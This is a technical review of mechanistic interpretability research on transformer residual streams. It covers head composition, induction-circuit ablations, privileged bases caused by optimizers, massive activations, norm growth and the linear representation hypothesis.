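| Model | Key: above / below chance | Query: above / below | Value: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
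| GPT-2 Large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In all seven models, more value-composition pairs lay below chance than above it. This means that most heads read their values from directions that earlier heads tend not to write. Wang does not settle on a reason. The pattern develops during training. In Pythia-160m, 7 percent of value pairs were below chance after 1,000 steps and 63 percent were below chance at the end. By step 1,000, many key and query pairs were already above chance and almost none were below.

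These percentages don't identify particular circuits, because training can push many components towards a few common directions and so make most pairs differ from random ones. Wang therefore used a stricter test to select individual connections, comparing each pair with other pairs of the same kind at the same distance in layers. In GPT-2 Small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidates passed. The query and key scores for Pythia also need some caution, because its rotary position method puts a rotation between the query and key matrices that depends on the distance between the tokens. Merullo and colleagues considered this an obstacle to computing the score at all. Wang multiplies the matrices without the rotation, which matches the model's own calculation only at distance zero.

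Most neuron pairs have absolute cosines consistent with random directions, but a small minority have much larger ones. GPT-2 Small has about 623 million pairs of an earlier and a later neuron. If their directions were random, about 14 pairs would have an absolute cosine of 0.2 or more, and none would reach 0.5. Wang found 140,927 above 0.2 and 2,066 above 0.5.

Wang then joined the heads of GPT-2 Small into a graph using the selected connections, and used a standard algorithm to divide the graph into five communities of densely linked heads. One community had 30 heads, including all five main induction heads. To test it, Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The drop in prediction error from the first block to the second measures how well the model copies. Wang replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their average values and measured how much this drop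 shrank.

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 Small | Number | Copying removed |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the 24 others | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Random sets of 30 heads, matched to the community layer by layer, removed a median of 1.9 percent. The fourth row is the most informative. Ablating head 4.11 and the 24 others separately does little damage, but ablating them together does a great deal, which suggests that they can compensate for one another. Ablating one head at a time would not reveal this.

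The method worked better in some models than in others. In GPT-2 Medium, intervening on the community removed 93.4 percent of copying, while intervening on the five induction heads removed only 4.7 percent. Random sets again had small effects there, but in GPT-Neo random sets of the same size removed 63.5 percent, so the GPT-Neo result is weak evidence for the method. In Pythia-2.8B, the community had 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, too many for a fair layer-by-layer comparison. Wang tested only this community because its function was known in advance.

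### Deleting two dimensions

Wang next looked for directions that the model's heads share. He added up how strongly all the attention, embedding and unembedding matrices couple to each direction of the stream and took the ten leading directions. From these he kept the two most strongly related to a token's position, compared with their relation to the token itself. For GPT-2 this needs only the weights, but Pythia has no position matrix, so Wang estimated one from activations. To delete the two directions, he subtracted the stream's component along them before every layer and before the unembedding.

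| Model | Copying removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Deleting two random dimensions removed at most 3 percent of copying and raised the loss by at most 0.2 nats, so these directions clearly matter. They also matter for much more than copying. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A rise of 1.3 nats cuts that probability to about 27 percent of its original value, on a geometric average, and a rise of 9.7 nats divides it by about 16,000. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. The edited Pythia-2.8B therefore predicts ordinary text about as badly as a uniform guess, or worse, so its failure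 to copy is unsurprising.

The GPT-2 results are better evidence. In GPT-2 Large, the error on the first random block hardly changed, while the error on the repeated block rose by about 10 nats. But in GPT-2 Small, ablating the 30-head community removed slightly more copying than deleting the two directions did, and it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, compared with 1.6 nats for deleting the directions. Many computations, rather than copying alone, seem to depend on the two directions.

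### Channels that weights permit and channels that inputs use

Wang describes the map as showing potential connections, not how much a model uses them. A high score means that the reader will pick up what the writer writes, but on a given text the writing neuron may be inactive, or the later head may attend to another token. Wang found that neuron pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 tended to be active together on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This makes it more likely that models use these connections, but two neurons can also be active together because both respond to the same earlier write. Merullo and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence because they changed the signal and observed the effect on the reader. Attribution graphs, covered in a later section, trace the connections used on a single prompt.

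Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, approached the difference from the other side by building new channels into a trained model. Oskin's main model has the architecture of GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, and was trained for the study. To estimate how many dimensions it uses, Oskin computed a participation ratio from the variances $\lambda_i$ of the stream along its principal directions:

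$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is 768 if all the variances are equal and 1 if one direction has all the variance. After excluding a few coordinates with extremely high variance, Oskin found ratios of roughly 170 to 195 in the middle layers, about a quarter of the width. The layers also seem to use largely the same directions, since layers 8 to 11 together gave 183, only slightly more than the highest value for any one of them, about 175.

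Oskin concludes that about 580 dimensions are free. This is probably too high, because a direction that represents a rare feature adds little variance and so hardly raises the ratio, yet the model may need it whenever the feature appears. By Oskin's own estimate, a random direction also has about 0.48 of its length inside the space that the model uses most.

Random directions nevertheless worked as channels. In one example, Oskin installed an attention head in layer 8 that responded to the token "did" and wrote along a random direction. A neuron installed in layer 10 read this direction and raised the logit of "good". Where the head responded, "good" rose from rank 920 to rank 3 among the model's predictions. Elsewhere its rank fell from 1751 to 1816, and the loss on other text rose by 0.111 nats. Of 24 such combinations of tokens, 96 percent had at least one setting that put the target in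 the top ten, but only 54 percent had one that did so while raising the loss by less than a tenth.

Writing a direction has a much larger effect when a neuron reads it. In a separate test, writing a direction in layer 8 promoted an unrelated target token by a factor of 1.1. Installing the reading neuron without the write had no effect on the target, but doing both promoted it by a factor of 3.5.

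Oskin also sent a signal to a neuron the model had learned in training, without installing anything. The neuron is in layer 10 and writes towards the token "around". Oskin took the direction of its input weights, corrected it for normalization, and added a multiple of it to the stream at layer 8. The neuron's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and "around" rose from rank 1116 to 32. When the neuron's output was deleted, the same addition moved the token only from rank 981 to 869, so about 90 percent of the effect passed through the neuron. The average over twelve neurons was 86 percent. Estimating the direction from activations instead of reading it from the weights lowered the figure to 55 percent.

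This experiment shows that the weights permit the channel and that a signal sent along it has the expected effect, but not that the model ever sends such a signal itself.

### Erasing what earlier layers wrote

A component can erase what an earlier component wrote to the residual stream only by adding the negative of that vector. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components do this, based on two patterns in the weights. Some MLP neurons have output vectors that point almost opposite to their input vectors. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$, so they write back the negative of what they read.

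Suppose a neuron reads along a unit vector $d$ and has output vector $-d$. If the residual stream's value along $d$ is 5, the neuron writes $-5d$ and the value drops to zero. With an output vector half as long, the value would drop to 2.5. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\cdot)$ can remove only positive values. The weights show that such a neuron would cancel what lies along $d$, but not which component wrote it. A later head that copies an earlier write can have the same composition score as one that erases it, because changing the sign of a matrix doesn't change its norm.

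*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau et al., 2023) reports a case of erasure in a four-layer transformer, where later heads consistently remove the output of an earlier head. Direct logit attribution is a common method that credits each component with the dot product of what it writes to the residual stream and a token's unembedding vector. These credits add up to the token's logit (apart from normalization), but they are misleading when later components erase what an earlier one wrote.

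For example, suppose an early head writes a vector that would raise the logit of "Paris" by 4. Components in the middle layers use the vector, and then a later head reads it and writes its negative.

| Component | Direct credit for "Paris" | Change in the logit if we remove the component |
|---|---|---|
| Early head | +4 | 0 |
| Later head | −4 | +4 |

The second column ignores what the middle layers do with the vector. Removing the early head would not change the output, because the later head would then have nothing to erase and would write nothing. Direct attribution nevertheless gives the early head a score of 4, suggesting that it promotes "Paris" and that the later head suppresses it. The early head's write may have been used only by the layers in between.

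Components often make opposite contributions, but this alone does not show that one is erasing what another wrote. In Oskin's main model, the contributions against the predicted token add up to a median of 20 times the net contribution in its favour. Two components' contributions can cancel even when the components read different things. To show erasure, an experimenter has to remove the earlier write and check that the later, opposite write disappears too.

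Oskin describes the bottom layers as erasing the input token, because the stream's alignment with that token starts at 0.45 and is gone within one layer. But alignment can fall either because a layer cancels the token's vector or because it adds a much larger vector in another direction, and we can't tell which happened from the alignment alone. The same problem affects Oskin's test of how long a write lasts. A direction added before layer 2 had a cosine of only 0.11 with the total change it caused at the end of the network, while directions added before layer 11 had cosines between 0.33 and 0.81. The original vector may still be in the sum, outweighed by what later layers wrote in response to it.

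Direct credit can also overstate the effect of removing components, because the remaining ones compensate. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest direct contributions to a prediction, the token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of those contributions, because the remaining components changed what they wrote.

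## Are all directions in the stream alike in practice?

Heads and neurons communicate along directions that can point anywhere in the stream. Each stream vector also has coordinates, the 768 separate numbers that GPT-2 Small stores. In theory these coordinates have no special role, because components read and write the stream only through matrices. We can rotate the stream with a matrix $R$ and adjust every read and write matrix to match:

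$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rx) = W_{\text{in}}\,x$$
$$Rx + (R\,W_{\text{out}})\,a = R\,(x + W_{\text{out}}\,a)$$

The first line ensures that every component reads exactly what it read before, and the second ensures that every write is correctly rotated. The new model therefore behaves like the old one, although all its coordinates have changed.

This symmetry doesn't make all directions equally important. In the rotated model, the two directions that Wang deleted to stop copying would have different coordinates but matter just as much. The symmetry gives us no reason, though, to expect the important directions to be the coordinate axes.

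Normalization complicates the symmetry argument. RMSNorm, a common variant of layer normalization, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Full layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which breaks the symmetry by singling out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). In both versions, the learned scales $\gamma$ usually break it too, because they differ between coordinates. In a trained pre-norm model, merging the mean subtraction and the scales into neighbouring matrices restores the exact symmetry. This doesn't work in a post-norm model, where the scales act on the stream itself.

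Storing a model's numbers in 4 bits saves memory but works badly when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses the symmetry to address this. It rotates the stream to spread out the large values, which leaves the model's output unchanged before rounding. A 4-bit LLaMA2-70B prepared this way kept 99 percent of its zero-shot performance. Theory does not explain why the large coordinates exist.

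### Looking for the cause

Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) asks why such large values fall on individual coordinates. In a stream with $d$ coordinates, a feature with a random direction should put only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length on each one, or 3.6 percent in GPT-2 Small. But in a 200-million-parameter model with 1280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test text.

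To avoid relying on a threshold, they computed the kurtosis of each stream vector, which measures how heavy the tails of its entries are:

$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

If features have random directions, the entries of the stream should look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector of 768 entries with only one nonzero entry has a kurtosis of about 766. The model's kurtosis values were far above 3, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought them down to almost exactly 3. A coordinate system whose axes are special in this way is called a privileged basis, though a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out.

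| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Train with RMSNorm and one scale for the whole vector | Tails at least as heavy |
| Rounding errors when the model runs | Rotate the trained model's matrices | Tiny changes in a loss of 3.02 nats |
| Rounding errors in training | Train with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers | Same loss, and a stream kurtosis of about 3 |

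In one version of the last test, all layers shared one rotation, and the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their own computation. In the other, every read and write had a different rotation, and only slight tails remained. The outliers therefore seem to depend on all layers working in the same coordinates. They are also unnecessary, because both models predicted text as well as the original.

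The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights in training. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (0.6, 0.8). Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), which points in a different direction. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (1, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0) and follows the gradient. Plain gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient in either case. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah considered Adam only a provisional explanation, because they had reached it by ruling out other causes.

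### Training with other optimizers

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD it stayed near zero, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive, and it does show that Adam caused the outliers in this small model, but it doesn't show that Adam is the only possible cause.

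A larger experiment points to a second cause. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. They used Muon, an optimizer that adjusts a weight matrix as a whole. Muon decomposes the gradient matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$ and uses $UV^\top$ as the update, so rotating the gradient simply rotates the update.

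| Optimizer | Normalization scales | Extra matrix at the embeddings | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | One per coordinate | No | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | One per coordinate | No | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | One per coordinate | Yes | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | A single scale | No | 67 |
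| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | A single scale | Yes | 0.04 |

The model in the third row was trained entirely without Adam and still has strong outliers, which largely disappear only with a single scale. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had removed the separate scales but kept Adam, and outliers remained. Either Adam or separate scales therefore seems to be enough to cause outliers. The model in the last row scored about as well on benchmarks as the Adam model (41.4 against 41.5 on average), and a version trained on a trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers. Park and colleagues did not test larger models.

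An experiment with SOAP, an optimizer that rescales updates in a rotated coordinate system, gives similar evidence. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features* (2024) combined SOAP with a redesigned transformer block in a 125-million-parameter model. Rounding to 8 bits raised this model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 14.71 to 14.87. It raised the perplexity of a pre-norm model trained with Adam from 16.00 to 63.4.

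How Adam produces outliers is less clear. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) proposes a mechanism based on work with image-compression networks. Rotating the features doesn't change the total size of their variances and correlations. Because Adam adjusts each coordinate separately, it is poor at building up correlations between coordinates, so more of the total ends up as large variances in single coordinates.

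### Massive activations

Large values in the stream come in two kinds. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are large at many tokens, while a massive activation is a single very large value in one coordinate at one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, define a massive activation as a value above 100 that is also at least roughly 1,000 times the median. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

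| Model | Largest value | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | The first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" |

In LLaMA2-7B these values appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Setting the four of them to zero at layer 2 made the model's perplexity infinite and lowered its average accuracy on five tests from 69 to 37 percent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. Setting the four values to their averages also did no harm, so the model depends on them but uses them as constants that carry almost no information about the text.

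*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few early MLP layers. Many recent models use MLPs that multiply two linear functions of their input, so doubling an input along a direction that both functions respond to can quadruple the output. When a token's vector lines up with such a direction, the MLP adds a huge vector to the stream, and it persists because the stream is the sum of every layer's output. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger to one coordinate of the MLP's input. Within a given model, it is the same coordinate for every text.

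Normalization turns such a token into nearly the same vector every time. For example, a vector of 4,096 entries might have 2,622 in one, 1,547 in another and 0.2 in the rest. Its root mean square is about 48, so after RMSNorm (with all scales set to 1) the two large entries become 55 and 33, and the others become 0.004. The next component can hardly read anything but the two large entries. The token's key is therefore almost constant, and many heads put most of their attention on that token, which is called an attention sink. A sink gives a head a place to attend when it has nothing useful to copy. Massive activations are one way to produce sinks, but Park and colleagues' model had sinks without them.

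### The stream grows with depth

The norm (length) of the whole stream vector also tends to increase from layer to layer. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the norm in the 48-layer GPT2-XL grew by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold over that range. In some of the models they examined, the norm fell in places. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

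Addition alone makes the stream grow somewhat, since the sum of $L$ independent writes of length 1 has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that the next layer must then write a vector of about that length to overwrite what is there. In GPT2-XL, however, Heimersheim and Turner observed much faster growth than writes unrelated to the existing stream would have produced.

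Heimersheim and Turner suggest that the stream's growth makes up for the difficulty of erasing old vectors. A component receives only the normalized stream, so the raw size of a vector it has to cancel is hard to determine from its input. A normalized value of 1 could come from a raw value of 5 or 50. Making new writes larger than old ones is easier, and it leaves the old ones relatively small. The weights are partly consistent with this explanation. The heads' $W_{OV}$ matrices grow at about the same rate as the attention layers' outputs, and in layers 30 to 43 the MLP outputs grow even on random inputs of fixed size. Heimersheim and Turner call their explanation of why models do this a guess.

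Virtual weights do not show this fading because they leave out normalization. With the same input weights, a write that gives a reading of 5 at layer 5 of GPT2-XL gives a reading of about 1 at layer 41. Ferrando and colleagues note that the norms of input matrices stay constant across layers while those of output matrices grow, so later components do not seem to compensate with larger input weights. The learned scales in the normalization can still offset some of the fading, and a component in between can amplify the earlier write.

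Some designers now limit the growth directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that normalizes each component's output and divides the running sum by the square root of the number of writes. With $h_n$ for the $n$-th write, this gives

$$x_n = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;x_{n-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\;h_n.$$

The division shrinks all the writes by the same factor, so it keeps the numbers small without changing any write's share of the total.

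### Comparing and editing stream vectors

Researchers often compare two stream vectors by their cosine similarity, but one large coordinate can dominate the result. Suppose two 768-dimensional vectors both have 50 in one coordinate, and their other 767 entries are unrelated, with a typical size of 1. The large coordinate contributes 2,500 to the dot product, and each vector's squared length is about 3,267, so the cosine is about 0.77. Without that coordinate, the cosine would be close to zero. Stream vectors of unrelated tokens tend to point in similar directions, which Ferrando and colleagues call anisotropy, so a high cosine alone is weak evidence that two tokens have similar meanings.

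Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, has the same weakness. If one token in 500 has a value of 2,600 in some coordinate and the rest have values near zero, that coordinate's variance is about 13,500, and the first principal component will point almost exactly along its axis. Subtracting the average vector does not help. Researchers can leave out the affected tokens, rescale the coordinates, or exclude the extreme coordinates, as Oskin did.

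Changing the optimizer may not spread the variance over many more directions. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that the effective rank of GPT-2 Medium's representations averaged 29.7 with Muon and 28.3 with Adam. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. Rotation does not change it, so a stream can have ordinary coordinates and still have most of its variance in a few directions.

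Directions with large variance do not necessarily affect the output directly either. In *Content based privilege transformer residual streams*, Guda found that the unembedding vector of the predicted token lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance. This is not very surprising, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart. The high-variance directions do affect the output indirectly. When Guda scrambled them during text generation, the output changed almost immediately, whereas scrambling random directions changed it after about 23 tokens on average. This may be partly because scrambling high-variance directions moves the stream further.

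Outliers can also disrupt the training of tools for analyzing the stream. The OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes an attempt to train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions, on a birdsong model. About 80 percent of the autoencoder's units never activated, because one coordinate of the stream was enormous. Recording the vectors after layer normalization solved the problem, because the normalization had learned to suppress that coordinate. A value can therefore be very large in the stream but small in the next component's input.

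Norm growth matters for steering, in which researchers add a vector to the stream to change the output. If the stream in GPT2-XL has length 100 at layer 5 and grows to 500 by layer 41, a steering vector of length 10 is a tenth of the stream's length at layer 5 but only a fiftieth at layer 41. A vector that works at one layer therefore needs rescaling at a later one, and its effect may still differ because fewer layers remain to process it. At a token with massive activations, where the stream in LLaMA2-7B can be about 3,000 long, the same vector would barely change the stream.

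### Special coordinates are not features

These outliers show that some axes of the stream are unusual, but not that each coordinate represents a feature. A few large coordinates are enough to produce a high kurtosis, and most of the 1280 coordinates in Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's model never exceeded the threshold. Massive activations are poor candidates for features because they barely change with the text.

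A few observations link learned features to outlier dimensions. *Really strong features found in residual stream* mentions a feature for the beginning and end of the first sentence that appears to line up with these dimensions, though its author had not yet confirmed this. Caples and Neuhaus also mention early evidence of such alignment. Neither observation concerns the ordinary coordinates, which make up most of the stream. The models trained with random rotations are stronger evidence against the idea, since they predicted text equally well and their streams showed no sign of special coordinates.

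## What does it mean to say that a feature is a direction, and why expect it?

Since the stream's coordinates do not generally stand for features, a feature's direction could point anywhere, and researchers have to say how they would recognise it. An early answer came from word embeddings. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported regularities in the embeddings of a recurrent language model, such as

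$$\mathrm{emb}(\text{king}) - \mathrm{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \mathrm{emb}(\text{man}) - \mathrm{emb}(\text{woman}).$$

If this holds, a single vector leads from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen", and we can call it a gender direction. Researchers tested this idea with analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" To answer, a program computes emb(woman) − emb(man) + emb(king) and picks the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the result.

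How well this works depends on the questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, scored 75 percent on analogy tests but less than 30 percent on BATS, a larger benchmark. One set of embeddings can therefore have nearly constant offsets for some relations and not for others. A correct answer shows only that no other word was closer to the predicted point, so the two offsets may still differ.

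Psychologists used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 1976 for the idea that people place numbers along a mental line. It became common in machine learning only recently. Lee and colleagues count 2 papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The phrase's meaning varies among these papers.

### A sum of scaled directions

The current use goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ and the activation vector is the sum

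$$h = \sum_i z_i W_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's value, meaning how strongly it is present. Suppose "this text is French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "this text is legal" has (0, 0, 1). A French contract with values 5 and 2 then gives the vector (3, 4, 2). The definition rules out a model in which "French" adds one vector in contracts and a different one in recipes.

Features can be complicated functions of the text, because only the step from feature values to the vector has to be linear. Recognising French, for example, may take several nonlinear layers.

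Whether a representation is linear also depends on what we count as a feature. In the first section's example, a property is present when two entries of the stream have the same sign, and no direction represents it. But if we treat the two signs as the features, the same vectors represent them linearly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues acknowledge this and do not settle on a definition of a feature. They mostly had in mind a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. That definition makes the hypothesis hard to test, because it already assumes that large enough networks give each feature its own neuron.

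Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, revised the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that the original had mixed two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and kept only the second. It has two parts:

- Composition as addition: when several features are present, their vectors add up.
- Intensity as scaling: a stronger feature has a longer vector that points the same way.

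Under this definition, a feature can fill a plane or a larger subspace, as long as it adds to the rest of the stream and scales with its intensity. If anger is a single feature that varies in intensity, a model that encoded "annoyed" and "furious" as different angles would violate the scaling condition. Olah expects that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions. If features did not add and scale, researchers would have to rethink basics such as how to interpret weights.

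Neither version implies that a later layer can recover the features. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), ignoring their lengths. The vector (1, 1) could represent the first two features together or the third alone. The representation is a sum of scaled directions, but no later layer can tell the two cases apart. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore splits the hypothesis into linear representation, the sum above, and linear accessibility, which means that a linear map can decode each feature. The next section covers how many features can meet both conditions at once.

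### Some features or all of them

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two forms of the claim that models represent features as directions. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are represented this way, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Finding many linear features is poor evidence for the strong form, because most of the searches could only have found linear ones.

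Smith's main argument against the strong form comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can have knowledge without representing it explicitly. A chess program could always move its knights legally without an internal variable for the rule. The rule might exist only as the combined effect of many small circuits, in which case no feature would represent it.

The strong form also doesn't assume that every direction has a meaning people can state. A network could store a counter for some internal procedure along a direction, as a computer program does for a loop. The counter would fit the strong form, but someone who looked only at the texts that activate it might never work out what it was.

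Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute. If researchers find a feature without a direction, a defender can reply that it was not one of the "some". They consider the strong form easier to refute, and cite the circular representations of weekdays reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). But Lee and colleagues state the strong form as a claim about all features, whereas Smith's wording also allows for "the vast majority", which a few exceptions do not refute. And a circle can count as linear by Olah's definition.

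An older hypothesis, which *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) traces to 2016 work by Bolukbasi and others, is stricter in a different way. It holds that a linear subspace contains all the information about a concept, so none should remain outside it. The study tested this by erasing candidate subspaces. Linear erasure removed most of the information about whether a verb was singular or plural, and also worked for some kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews. However, the hypothesis requires erasure to remove all the information. A direction can be enough to read a feature even if the model also encodes that feature elsewhere.

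### Offsets, reads and additions

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, identify three things people mean when they call a concept linear:

| Sense | Claim for the concept "male or female" |
|---|---|
| Subspace | The offsets from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are parallel |
| Measurement | A linear function of the stream gives the log-odds that the next word is female |
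| Intervention | Adding a vector to the stream at "He is the" turns the prediction from "king" to "queen" and leaves other concepts alone |

At the last layer, the first two senses coincide. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the vector that the unembedding receives for text $x$, and let $\gamma(y)$ be the unembedding vector of token $y$. The softmax makes the probability of $y$ proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$. If we divide the probabilities of two tokens, the normalizing sum cancels, which leaves

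$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

So the offset between two words' unembedding vectors is the direction that measures how much more likely one word is than the other. If the offsets of many male and female word pairs are parallel, the same direction measures this relative likelihood for every pair.

We may need to add a different vector to change the prediction. For example, a made-up vocabulary could have four words with two-dimensional unembedding vectors: "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), and the French "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The offset for gender is (1, 0) in both languages, and the offset from English to French is (1, 1) for both genders.

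| Vector added to λ(x) | Change in log-odds of "queen" against "king" | Change in log-odds of "roi" against "king" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |

Adding the gender offset also pushes the model towards French, because the two offsets are not orthogonal. To change the gender and keep the language, we have to add (1, −1) instead.

Gender and language are what Park and colleagues call causally separable concepts. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) defines the term, intervening on one concept does not affect the distribution of the other. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. The one that Park and colleagues use is

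$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. For the four words above,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 8 \end{bmatrix},$$

and the two offsets now have an inner product of zero, whereas their ordinary dot product was 1. Multiplying the gender offset by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives (4, −4), which points in the direction we had to add. The causal inner product thus turns a direction for reading a concept into a direction for changing it. Park and colleagues prove this in general, on the condition that the concept and enough others, each causally separable from it, together form a basis. For a 768-dimensional stream, that takes 767 other concepts.

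The model's predictions do not fix the angles between unembedding vectors, so they do not single out the ordinary dot product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if we replace every $\gamma(y)$ by $A(\gamma(y)-\gamma_0)$ and every $\lambda(x)$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$, for any invertible matrix $A$ and any fixed vector $\gamma_0$, the logits for a given text all change by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. This replacement can change the angles almost arbitrarily. Choosing $A = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, an operation known as whitening, turns the causal inner product into an ordinary dot product.

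### Does the orthogonality mean anything?

In LLaMA2-7B, Park and colleagues found directions for concepts such as gender, plural forms, English to French, and country to capital, and the directions for causally separable concepts were nearly orthogonal. Critics replied that this would have happened anyway, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal too. Golechha and Nandi (2024), in *The geometry of feelings and nonsense*, raised the problem using random concepts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, added that whitening itself makes "almost everything almost orthogonal". Whitening equalises variance across directions, which removes the shared directions that would otherwise make unrelated vectors look similar.

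Park and others later extended the theory to hierarchies, where it predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". The cosine was indeed close to zero, in contrast to a comparison with random vectors. Lee and colleagues consider the contrast uninformative. If $r$ is a random vector, it is nearly orthogonal to $v_{\text{mammal}}$, so

$$(v_{\text{mammal}} - r)^\top r \approx -\lVert r\rVert^2,$$

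which is never close to zero. For vectors of equal length the cosine is about −0.71, whatever the model has learned.

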